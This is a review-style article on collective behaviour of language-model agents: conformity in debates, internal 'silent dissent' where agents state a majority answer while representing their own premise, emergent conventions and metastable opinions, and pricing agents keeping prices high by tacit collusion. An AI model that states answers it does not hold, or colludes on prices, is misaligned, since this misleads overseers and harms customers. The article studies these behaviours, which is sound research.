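In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants gave the same wrong answer in about 32% of these trials. Conformity here means changing a stated answer because others state a different one, whatever their reasons. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark of conformity in groups of language models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses a setup close to Asch's, in which a model sees seven peers that all chose the same wrong option.

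How often a model gives in to a wrong group depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), a unanimous wrong group made models abandon a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact in their own words, averaged over 23 open models. A list of options may protect the model because it still contains the right answer, whereas in free recall the model sees only its own answer and the one its peers give.

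Peers can also correct a wrong answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested both effects in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four open models and seven sets of questions. Peer agreement misled models that had been right much more easily than it corrected models that had been wrong. Models also chose a peer's answer more often when a label presented that peer as an authority, whether or not the answer was correct.

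Experiments with planted majorities show how agents respond to pressure but not how often it arises, because in a real debate a wrong majority has to come from the agents' own mistakes. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied such debates on logic puzzles. The agents must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, which are knaves, who always lie, and which are spies, who may do either. Each of three or four agents first assigns all the roles alone. They then discuss one character at a time, and each agent decides after every discussion whether to change its mind.

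An agent that began a discussion in a correct majority stayed right in more than 97% of cases. An agent that began in a wrong majority ended up right in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini, and 3.6% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These last three rates measure how seldom agents abandon a shared mistake, so they are little evidence of how often an agent gives up a correct answer under pressure. Overturned wrong majorities were rare, but they improved the final score more than any other kind of change. The worked multiplication above depends on agents abandoning a shared mistake, which most of the agents could not be relied on to do.

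### Changes of mind that no peer caused

Agents also change their answers when nobody contradicts them, and a benchmark that only compares answers before and after agents see their peers' responses counts those changes as conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of change. Five agents running on GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 of the questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

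Without peers, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw what the others had chosen. This is a stricter measure of conformity, because the agents had kept these answers when alone and had received no arguments. By comparison, 47% of all answers changed when the agents saw their peers' choices.

Agents changed their answers to conform 960 times. In 349 of these changes a wrong answer became right, in 295 a right answer became wrong, and in 316 one wrong answer replaced another. Among agents with similar support from their peers, Hao and colleagues found that about 33% of the wrong agents with at least one correct peer moved to the correct answer, while about 24% of the correct agents moved to a wrong one. This contradicts what Qu and colleagues found with different models and a different way of arranging the peers,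 so whether conformity helps or hurts isn't a fixed property of language models. Even in Hao and colleagues' more favourable study, half of the agents that stuck to a wrong answer on their own had no correct peer to learn from.

Agents were influenced more by how many peers gave an answer than by whether it was correct. In a controlled experiment, Hao and colleagues gave agents constructed answers from four peers. Agents answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer made little difference, which is the same obstacle the puzzle-solving agents met.

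Seeing a peer's reasons did not reliably lead an agent to the right answer either. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave only the answer, and in 87.0% when the peer added a plausible false argument. Text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing raised GPT-4o's rate to 78.2%, but it lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate to 11.8%, from 23.8% for a plain assertion that the answer was correct. Because the cases were chosen for being easy to mislead, these rates overstate how often ordinary debates go wrong, but a specific false argument increased adoption of the wrong answer in all three models tested.

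Debate made the group's decisions no more accurate than silent reconsideration did. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote on the opening answers was right 76.22% of the time. A vote after silent reconsideration and a vote after a debate with full reasoning were both right 77.35% of the time, though the debate used 57% more tokens. Compared with silent reconsideration, the debate corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 42.2% after reconsideration to 45.9% after debate, so scoring only the individual agents would have wrongly suggested that debate improved the group's decisions. All five agents ran on one model and exchanged answers only once, so the result may not carry over to groups that mix models or to longer debates.

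### Silent dissent

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have changed its mind or only what it says. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for the difference inside the model. They used questions with an unstated middle step, which they call the bridge. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família, a model has to work out "Spain" before it can answer "Madrid".

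The agent first answers alone, and the experiment continues only with questions it gets right. Three scripted peers then all state the same wrong answer, such as Rome, the right answer to a question about a different country. A moderator asks the agent to answer again. As its second answer begins, Ni and Zou read the model's internal state, the set of numbers that each layer of the network receives, changes and passes on. They use a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns the state at an intermediate layer into a ranking of the words the model is poised to produce.

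Ni and Zou measured how often the original bridge ranked among the top 100 of the model's 128,000 or more vocabulary entries, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. A score of 0 means the bridge appeared as often as the unrelated name, and a score of 1 means the bridge always appeared and the unrelated name never did. They fixed the layers and hypotheses before collecting each model's test data. In a second experiment, they replaced the agent's earlier answer in the transcript with a note that it had submitted one. The table gives the results for both versions. The scores come only from agents that gave in.

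| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had just stated the majority's answer still represented the premise behind their own earlier answer. When that earlier answer was hidden from them, agents in all four models did. These agents couldn't have read the premise back from what they had written, so the model must have worked it out again from the question while giving an answer that contradicts it. Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, though only barely in Llama.

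Hiding an agent's earlier answer changed its behaviour even more than it changed its internal state. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 8% of the questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not, though the two transcripts differed only in that one line. A model continues the text it is given, so a transcript in which the agent has already said "Madrid" may make "Madrid" the natural continuation. But Llama gave in less often when its earlier answer was hidden (71%, down from 90%), so a designer can't assume that showing agents their earlier answers will always make them give in less. Ni and Zou did not preregister this comparison and treat it as exploratory.

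Agents also found it harder to resist an error in a premise that nobody had discussed than an open mistake in the last step. When the earlier answer was visible, peers that also asserted a wrong bridge won over at least as many agents as peers that gave only the wrong answer, and about twice as many with Gemma (52% against 25%). When the peers stated the right bridge and only then went wrong, three of the models gave in on at most 8% of questions.

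Ni and Zou also tested whether the leftover premise could still affect the answer by pushing the internal state of agents that had given in towards the original bridge. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely next output in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated name. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B, at 19% compared with 9%, and absent in Gemma and Llama.

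A model can represent a premise without believing it. It may compute "Spain" because the question mentions a Spanish building, whether or not it would stand by the answer. The score also depends on the cut-off. With the top 10 words instead of the top 100, Qwen3.5-4B's score falls to 0.12 and the others fall to zero. A low score can't show that an agent was persuaded, because in three models, agents told to give a particular answer also scored close to zero. The questions cover only the 3% to 9% of available facts that each model knew well enough to answer step by step. The capital-city example is the least typical, because agents of three models never gave in on such questions. They gave in on less familiar facts, such as a person's country of birth.

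When three copies of a model debated without a script, agents rarely gave up a known fact to join a wrong peer. Only Llama had enough such cases to measure (29), and those agents still represented their original bridge, with a score of 0.20. Ni and Zou also tested a vote in which the software counts the answers agents represent instead of the ones they state. In the first round of revision, the stated answers were at least as accurate in every model, for example 76% against 71% in Qwen3.5-4B. The agents' internal representations can show that a consensus has less support than the stated answers suggest, but not which side is right.

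### Where discussion helps

Debate succeeded most clearly on the logic puzzles. With four characters, a vote on the opening answers solved 17% of the puzzles, and a vote after the debate solved 69%. With eight characters, the figures were 3% and 36%. A stronger model broke ties in the final vote, but this can't account for most of the gain, because individual agents also became more accurate, going from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles.

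Two features of this setup favour discussion. An agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements, which makes a right answer easier to defend than a remembered fact. The teams were also uneven, so in the opening vote two weak agents could outvote a strong one that had the solution. However, Wu and colleagues did not compare the debate with agents that went through the characters one at a time on their own. Some of the gain may come from this more careful procedure, as Hao and colleagues' results with reconsidering agents suggest.

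How well a decision rule works also depends on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares rules for ending a debate and reports that consensus rules did 2.8% better on knowledge questions, while voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks.

### Remedies and what they gained

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to resist the group. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* finds that such instructions make a model reject correct peers along with wrong ones, because the model has only its own answer and its peers' to go by. Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they predicted which agents were likely to switch answers and gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches in that group fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. The same kind of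 prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when they instead selected agents that were right and at high risk of being misled, but that selection requires an answer key.

Another proposal is to hide who gave each answer. This should remove the influence of authority labels, which Qu and colleagues measured and which did not depend on whether the answer was correct. It can't remove the influence of several peers agreeing, because agents also gave in to the scripted peers in *Silent Dissent*, which had no titles.

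Some designs protect minority answers after the debate ends. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three agents from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of those. Overturning the majority in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, while always siding with the dissenter would have lowered it by 19 points.

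He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier on records of the debates, such as how often each side's reasoning was endorsed and whether the dissenter held its position throughout. The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 1.71 points. It improved results on all six benchmarks, but He and colleagues had tuned its threshold for overturning a vote separately on each. One benchmark had only 33 split votes, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect a lucky choice of threshold. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the largest gain was 1.08 points.

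He and colleagues also let GPT-4o read the debates and overrule the majority. It overturned 164 votes, 70 correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. They attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters, but at least part of the loss came from overruling the majority too readily. The judge was right in 43% of its reversals, while only a quarter of all dissenters were right, so it had some ability to recognise good minority arguments. When the classifier used only GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments and could decline to act on weak ones, accuracy rose by 0.57 points.

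Mixing models makes each agent more likely to meet a peer that makes different mistakes. In the logic puzzles, mixed teams of strong models did slightly but consistently better than copies of one strong model, and no change to the discussion made up for the weakness of a team of only weak agents. Giving copies of one model different roles sometimes helps too. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B personas such as doctor and psychologist, the debaters scored 84.2% on professional medicine after two rounds, compared with 82.4% for a vote without discussion. On school mathematics, the debaters with personas scored only 80.3%, far below the vote's 93.7%.

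The largest reported gains come from controlling which agents see each other's answers. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks to steer a debate among three agents. After each round, one network chooses which peers' answers each agent will see, and the other adjusts the randomness of the agent's next answer. Neither network changes the language models. With Qwen3-8B, the system averaged 72.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for plain debate and 65.2% for a vote without discussion. It used a third as many tokens as plain debate, but more than twice as many as the vote. On four sets of general questions, the system scored 73.7%, the vote 68.2% and plain debate 65.5%.

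With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, steered debate scored 62.6% in mathematics and plain debate scored 49.3%. The comparison didn't include a vote without discussion, so we can't tell from it how much better the agents did than they would have without talking. The networks learned from questions with known answers, so they had a little of the information that Choi and colleagues' cheating software had in full about which answers should spread.

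## When does a population settle on a position its members would not choose?

Some questions have no right answer, and agents only need to give the same answer, just as drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. A practice that people follow because everyone else does is a convention. Populations of language-model agents form conventions without anyone directing them, and they often settle on one that you would not predict from a single agent's first choice. On matters of opinion, a population can also keep a position that its members lean against.

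### One name without a leader

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), populations of 24 agents play the naming game, which earlier studies ran with people and with very simple simulated players. In each interaction, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists both players' letters and the points earned in its last five interactions. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a population, so the agents have a reason to match their partner but none to bring the whole group into agreement.

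The populations still ended up using a single letter. Those running on Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 population rounds, each of which has as many interactions as there are agents. The older Llama-2-70B took longer. Llama-3-70B populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

The process is easier to follow with only two letters, Q and M. After its first interaction, Llama-3.1-70B repeated its letter 99.4% of the time if the agents had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if they had not. When an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M, the two therefore usually swap letters, and neither letter becomes more common. But the pairings are random, so one letter will at some point be slightly more common. That letter then enters more agents' memories, which makes those agents more likely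 to choose it, and its lead grows until no agent remembers the other letter.

This kind of agreement doesn't take much intelligence. Players in the simplest theoretical version of the naming game only follow a fixed rule about which words to keep, and they reach one name in much the same way. The letter the language models agreed on is more surprising.

### A preference that first choices do not show

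If the letters are interchangeable, each should win about equally often, but some won far more often than others. For example, when Llama-3-70B agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on A. Single agents already preferred A before interacting with others, so the group only amplified their preference.

Single agents had no detectable preference between Q and M. Llama-3.1-70B agents with nothing in their memory chose M 5,079 times in 10,000, yet all 40 populations of them settled on M. So did all 40 populations of Llama-3-70B, whose single agents had chosen M slightly less than half the time, and 36 of the 40 populations of Llama-2-70B. Only 26 of the 40 Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations settled on M, which is weak evidence of a collective preference, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Llama-3-70B populations also had no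 clear winner between F and J, choosing F in only 24 of 40 runs.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M to the way Llama-3.1-70B responds to its own history. Its agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. Agents that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, returned to M 84.8% of the time. Agents with the reverse history returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Without a bias between the letters, the two figures would be the same. The bias is small at first, but each extra M enters another agent's memory, where it can affect that agent's later choices.

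The agents were therefore unbiased only in their first choice. A single copy of the model already favoured M when given certain records, and a tester could have found this by giving one agent invented records. A test with an empty record misses the bias, and in ordinary use the records that reveal it come only from interaction. A version of Llama-3.1-70B without instruction training also went from an even first choice to choosing one name 63% of the time in its second interaction, so that training did not create this kind of bias.

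### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have been repeating what they had read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup reminded them of. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat its choice after a success. Fewer predicted that the game would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed to a rule in the simulation's code that trims an agent's list of names after a match, which in their view makes it trivial that the agent repeats the matched name.

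In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that the models had misread the game. When asked, every model they tested assumed that it faced one opponent. The textbook advice for a game with one opponent is to keep the first choice that succeeds. In a population, this would prevent agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters. Models repeating textbook advice should also keep an established convention, but Llama-3.1-70B populations that started in full agreement on Q switched to M on their own.

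The objection weakens the claim that the agents invented social order from scratch. It applies much less to the collective preference, since no textbook recommends M over Q. A collective preference also appeared when the names were random six-character strings that single agents chose equally often.

### How firmly a convention holds

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable the agreement was by starting populations in full agreement on one letter and adding committed agents, which always play the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took for the rest of the population to switch.

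| Model | Population | Needed to end agreement on Q | Needed to end agreement on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. For every language model except Claude, which had the weakest collective preference, agreement on the letter that populations favour was harder to break than agreement on the other letter. The exact percentages are less reliable than this pattern. Most of the models had only 30 population rounds to switch, so smaller groups might have succeeded with more time. The 2% figure came from Llama-3-70B, which was tested with a larger population, a shorter memory and only three runs.

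Later work supports the finding that the threshold depends on the pair of names. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated thresholds for very large populations choosing between words for emotions. With a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% moved a population from one word to another, while the reverse move took more than 63%. For another pair, the population switched words with no committed agents, and no committed group of any size could reverse the switch. A convention that is stable against one alternative can therefore be fragile against another, so a single test reveals little about its stability.

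### Fifty agents and two opinions

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching. De Marzo and colleagues removed that incentive and still found populations that followed their majority.

In a simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, 50 copies of one model start out with some holding one opinion and the rest the opposite one. The software picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the opinions the other 49 support, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The answer replaces the agent's old opinion, and the software picks the next agent. The names on the list are random characters, and its order changes every time. Agents have no memory, and their prompts include neither reasons for any opinion nor the opinion they held before. The researchers ran nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

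When populations of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs went each way. When 45 did, the starting majority overrode the tendency towards self-identification, and almost every population stayed with biological sex classification.

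This did not happen with every topic or model. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's populations ended up supporting renewable energy from every starting point. On the pair of positions where Gemma's populations had become trapped, populations of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification even when nearly all of their agents started on the other side.

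### The mathematics of getting stuck

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how each agent's answer depends on the list it sees. Call the opinions A and B, and let m be the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0, and 45 of 50 agents supporting A give m = 0.8. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent picks A fits one formula:

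P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number β sets how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent answers at random whatever the others support, and at a high β even a modest majority nearly decides its answer. The number h is the agent's own leaning, positive if it leans towards A. In a group of 50, a leaning of h = 0.2 has the same effect on the agent's answer as five of B's supporters moving to A.

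With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split leans towards A, picking it 69% of the time. But it mostly goes along with a large majority, and picks A only 8% of the time if 45 of 50 agents support B.

The next step is to work out where a whole group of such agents comes to rest. Count each supporter of A as +1 and each supporter of B as −1, so that m is the group's average. An agent that answers now contributes, on average,

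P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = 2P(m) − 1 = tanh[β(m + h)]

If this is larger than m, new answers push the average up, and if it is smaller, they push it down. The group can only rest where the two are equal:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

For β = 2 and h = 0.2, this equation has three solutions. At m ≈ 0.98, nearly everyone supports A, as their own leaning suggests. At m ≈ −0.87, about 47 of 50 agents support B. The third solution, m ≈ −0.43, where about 36 of 50 support B, is a tipping point, because the group moves away from it on either side. A population that starts with 30 supporters of B will tend to drift back to A, while one that starts with 40 will tend to gain more until about 47 support B, and stay there. This is a metastable state, a group position that persists for a long time although the members' own leanings point the other way.

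When agents lean more strongly towards A, the resting place on B's side and the tipping point move closer together until they meet and disappear. The boundary of the metastable region is the value of h at which they meet. On a graph, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] then just touches the straight line m, so both have the same slope at that point. The slope of the line is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m there, the condition becomes

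β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

The sign is negative because a group that leans towards A gets stuck on B's side. The resting condition also gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the value of m yields the largest leaning that can still leave a group stuck:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

At β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.881/2 ≈ 0.27. A population can stay stuck against its leaning if |h| is below this value. Agents with leanings this weak pick their preferred opinion less than about 74% of the time when the list is evenly split. With h = 0.3, the equation has no solution on B's side, and even a population that unanimously holds B eventually returns to A. A stronger pull of the majority raises h_c, to about 0.43 at β = 3. If β is 1 or less, no population gets stuck, however weak its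 leaning.

Physicists use the same equation in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, where atoms tend to point the way the average atom points while an outside field pulls them all in one direction. The equation is exact only for an infinitely large group. In a group of 50, chance will eventually push a stuck population past the tipping point, so the stuck state is long-lived but not permanent.

### How many opinions can trap a group

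De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary with new simulations. For each model, they took 20 random pairs and started ten populations per pair with about 95% of the agents on the side that the model leans against. The formula separated the pairs on which populations stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the side the model favours. This is good evidence for the mathematics, because β and h describe how one agent answers a list, and the boundary calculated from them also held for whole populations over time.

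De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the pairs fell inside the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash they tested, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The majority had a weaker pull on small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which had fewer such pairs. They conclude that most of the pairs they tested are vulnerable, which is true of Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not of GPT-5 mini.

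They also expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because larger models follow the majority more closely. The evidence is three comparisons of a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. GPT-5 mini's low share suggests that capability is not the only factor.

The shares also depend on the test conditions. Four of the nine models can reason at length before they answer, and De Marzo and colleagues turned this off or set it to the minimum, so the results are for quick replies. They also tested three of the models with five wordings of the introduction to the list. The S-shaped curve appeared every time, but β and h changed enough that a pair could fall inside the region with one wording and outside it with another.

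### A shift that outlasts its cause

A metastable state matters more if a temporary influence can move a population into it. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding agents that never change their opinion. They added 35 such agents, all supporting biological sex classification, to a Gemma population of 50 that supported self-identification. The population adopted the new agents' opinion and kept it after they left. When the topic was renewable versus non-renewable energy, the population returned to its earlier position once the extra agents left, even when there were 225 of them.

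The equation accounts for both outcomes. While the extra agents are present, every list contains their opinion, which can push the regular agents past the tipping point. If the pair is inside the metastable region, the regular agents then drift to the other resting place, even after the extra agents leave. If the pair is outside the region, there is no other resting place, so the group returns to its original position. The agents have no memory, so any lasting effect of the extra agents is found only in the population's current position.

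De Marzo and colleagues also raised and lowered the number of extra agents step by step. With the same number present, the population's opinion depended on which side had been stronger before. Part of this difference may be due to delay, because they allowed only 50 updates after each change. If an update means one agent's answer, as in their main simulation, each agent answered about once before the number changed again. The experiment in which the extra agents left for good doesn't have this weakness.

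### What the word "misaligned" covers

By "misaligned", De Marzo and colleagues mean only that the stuck populations have moved away from the position the models lean toward on their own. They also write that each agent in such a population would pass standard safety tests if questioned alone, but they report no such tests.

The formula gives some reason to doubt that the result extends to dangerous behaviour. Populations get stuck on opinions where their members' leaning is weak. If developers train models to lean very strongly against, for example, helping someone to build a weapon, h would be large and a stuck state unlikely. None of the 100 pairs is such a case, so the experiment doesn't test this.

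The setup also gives the agents little basis for resisting the group, because each sees only a tally and has to name a side, without any arguments and without knowing which side it supported a moment ago. Agents that remember their opinion might keep it, although Ni and Zou's experiment with hidden answers suggests that this depends on the model. Agents that exchange reasons might talk one another out of a bad position or further into it.

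The researchers created the large majorities against the agents' leaning, either by starting the population that way or by adding agents that never changed their position. Gemma's evenly split populations went the way their members leaned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a population would often reach such a majority unaided. The naming game is better evidence on how populations reach one, since its agents began with empty memories and no planted majority, though they agreed only on a letter.

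### When the number of agents decides

Changing only the size of the group can change the outcome of the naming game. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) let populations of different sizes agree on one of two words, using eleven pairs such as "her" and "his" from a test for social stereotypes. Asking a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in large populations, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions, then simulated agents that chose words with these probabilities. They compared Phi-4's recorded probabilities with its actual answers for 64 memories and found a significant difference in four, about as many as chance would produce.

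In populations of 24, interaction strengthened some of the single agents' preferences, created new ones and reversed a few. Single Llama 3.1 70B agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but as the population grew, the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and finally 100%. Single agents of all four models behaved almost alike when choosing between "her" and "his", yet populations of Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". The words are only labels in a game, so "bias" here means uneven odds, not prejudice.

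Population size matters because luck has less effect in a large group. A coin that lands heads 56% of the time gives more heads than tails in about 66% of series of 11 tosses, but in practically every series of 1,001. Likewise, an early run of lucky matches can lead a small population to settle on either word, while in a large one such runs cancel out and the agents' slight bias toward one word determines the outcome. Above a certain size, the result is always the same, except that large Llama populations never settled on a word for two pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more". That size was 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

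A tester who tries a dozen agents may see a mixture of outcomes where ten thousand agents would always produce one. But the word a large population settles on can depend on where it starts. Flint and colleagues calculated that, for GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven word pairs. A large population that starts with empty memories settles on the favoured word, while one that already uses the other word keeps it.

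In opinion experiments with three models and groups of 20 to 500 agents, De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority's influence stayed the same or grew with group size, while the agents' own leaning tended to shrink. Larger groups also fluctuate less by chance, so they should take longer to leave a position they are stuck in. Adding agents makes a population's behaviour more predictable, but the prediction depends on where the population starts.

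### Who meets whom

In all of these experiments, every agent could meet or see every other agent, which is seldom true of real systems. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks in which most of them meet only a few fixed partners. Sparse networks slowed agreement by a factor of up to twelve for some words, but they rarely changed which word the agents agreed on. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 ended with the same word on every kind of network.

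The two exceptions were both GPT-4o populations. In a population of 100,000 where everyone could meet everyone, "she" always beat "he". In a population of the same size where each agent had only four partners, "he" won every time.

For most models, it took fewer committed agents to overturn a convention on a network than in a population where everyone could meet, so thresholds from fully mixed populations may overstate how stable conventions are. On the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest partners.

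## How do pricing agents reach high prices without agreeing on them?

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching each other, so they had a reason to agree from the first round. Two sellers of similar products have the opposite incentive, because each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other. If both keep undercutting, prices fall until another cut would no longer raise profit. Language-model agents that set prices against each other often keep them well above that level, although they can't send messages and nobody has asked them to cooperate.

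The most detailed evidence comes from Fish and colleagues, who ran their main experiment in the winter of 2023–24. By August 2026 they had added a newer model and several variations of the market.

### What a price cut earns

The market has two firms with one product each and runs for 300 periods. In each period both agents name a price at the same time, and a formula determines how much each firm sells. With the standard settings, firm 1 sells

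q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Economists call this logit demand. It can be read as 100 customers who each buy from firm 1, buy from firm 2 or buy nothing. The 2 is the quality of both products, and a product attracts more customers the further its price is below 2. The 0.25 sets how different the products seem to customers. The smaller it is, the more customers a firm gains by slightly undercutting its rival. The final 1 stands for buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

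If firm 1 raises its price a little, it earns more on each unit but loses some customers. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, shows that the two effects balance when p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), where s is the firm's share of the 100 customers. When both firms follow this rule, each charges about 1.47. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and it serves as the competitive price in these experiments. A single owner of both firms would lose only the customers who stop buying, since those who switch firms still buy from the same owner. The rule then becomes p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s), which gives the monopoly price of about 1.93. Economists call any price above the competitive one supracompetitive.

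| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1 sells | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.60 | 1.93 | 68 | 41 | 17 |

The last row shows why high prices should be hard to keep. If both firms charge 1.93, firm 1 can raise its profit in that period from 34 to 41 by cutting its price to 1.60. But if firm 2 responds by charging 1.47 from then on, firm 1 can earn at most 22 in each later period, at least 12 less than before the cut.

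Whether the cut pays depends on how much firm 1 cares about the future. Let δ be the value it puts on one unit of profit in the next period, compared with one unit now. Holding the price at 1.93 is at least as good as cutting it if

34/(1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ (41 − 34)/(41 − 22) ≈ 0.37

A seller that values a dollar of next period's profit at 37 cents or more today therefore has reason not to cut its price, as long as it expects its rival to retaliate. If the rival never retaliates, cutting the price raises the seller's profit in every period. When sellers keep prices high because of such expectations, without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

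### What the agents see

Before each decision, an agent receives a text with its goal, the cost of a unit and a price above which no customer would buy. The text also lists both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It doesn't include the demand formula or mention that the rival is a computer program.

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so in every period each agent writes itself two notes, one with its plans and one with its insights, which it reads in the next period. When Fish and colleagues made an agent the only seller, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with the notes and in only 6 of 12 without them.

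In one published example, the agent opened at 1.50 while its rival charged 3.75. In the fourth round it earned 53 by charging 1.75 against the rival's 2.50. The prices then moved closer together, and in the eighth round both firms charged 1.85 and earned about 33 each, close to the monopoly profit. In the ninth, both charged 1.80.

The main experiment compares two sets of instructions, P1 and P2. Both make the user's long-run profit the top priority. P1 repeats that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. P2 instead encourages the agent to try risky or aggressive prices and points out that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

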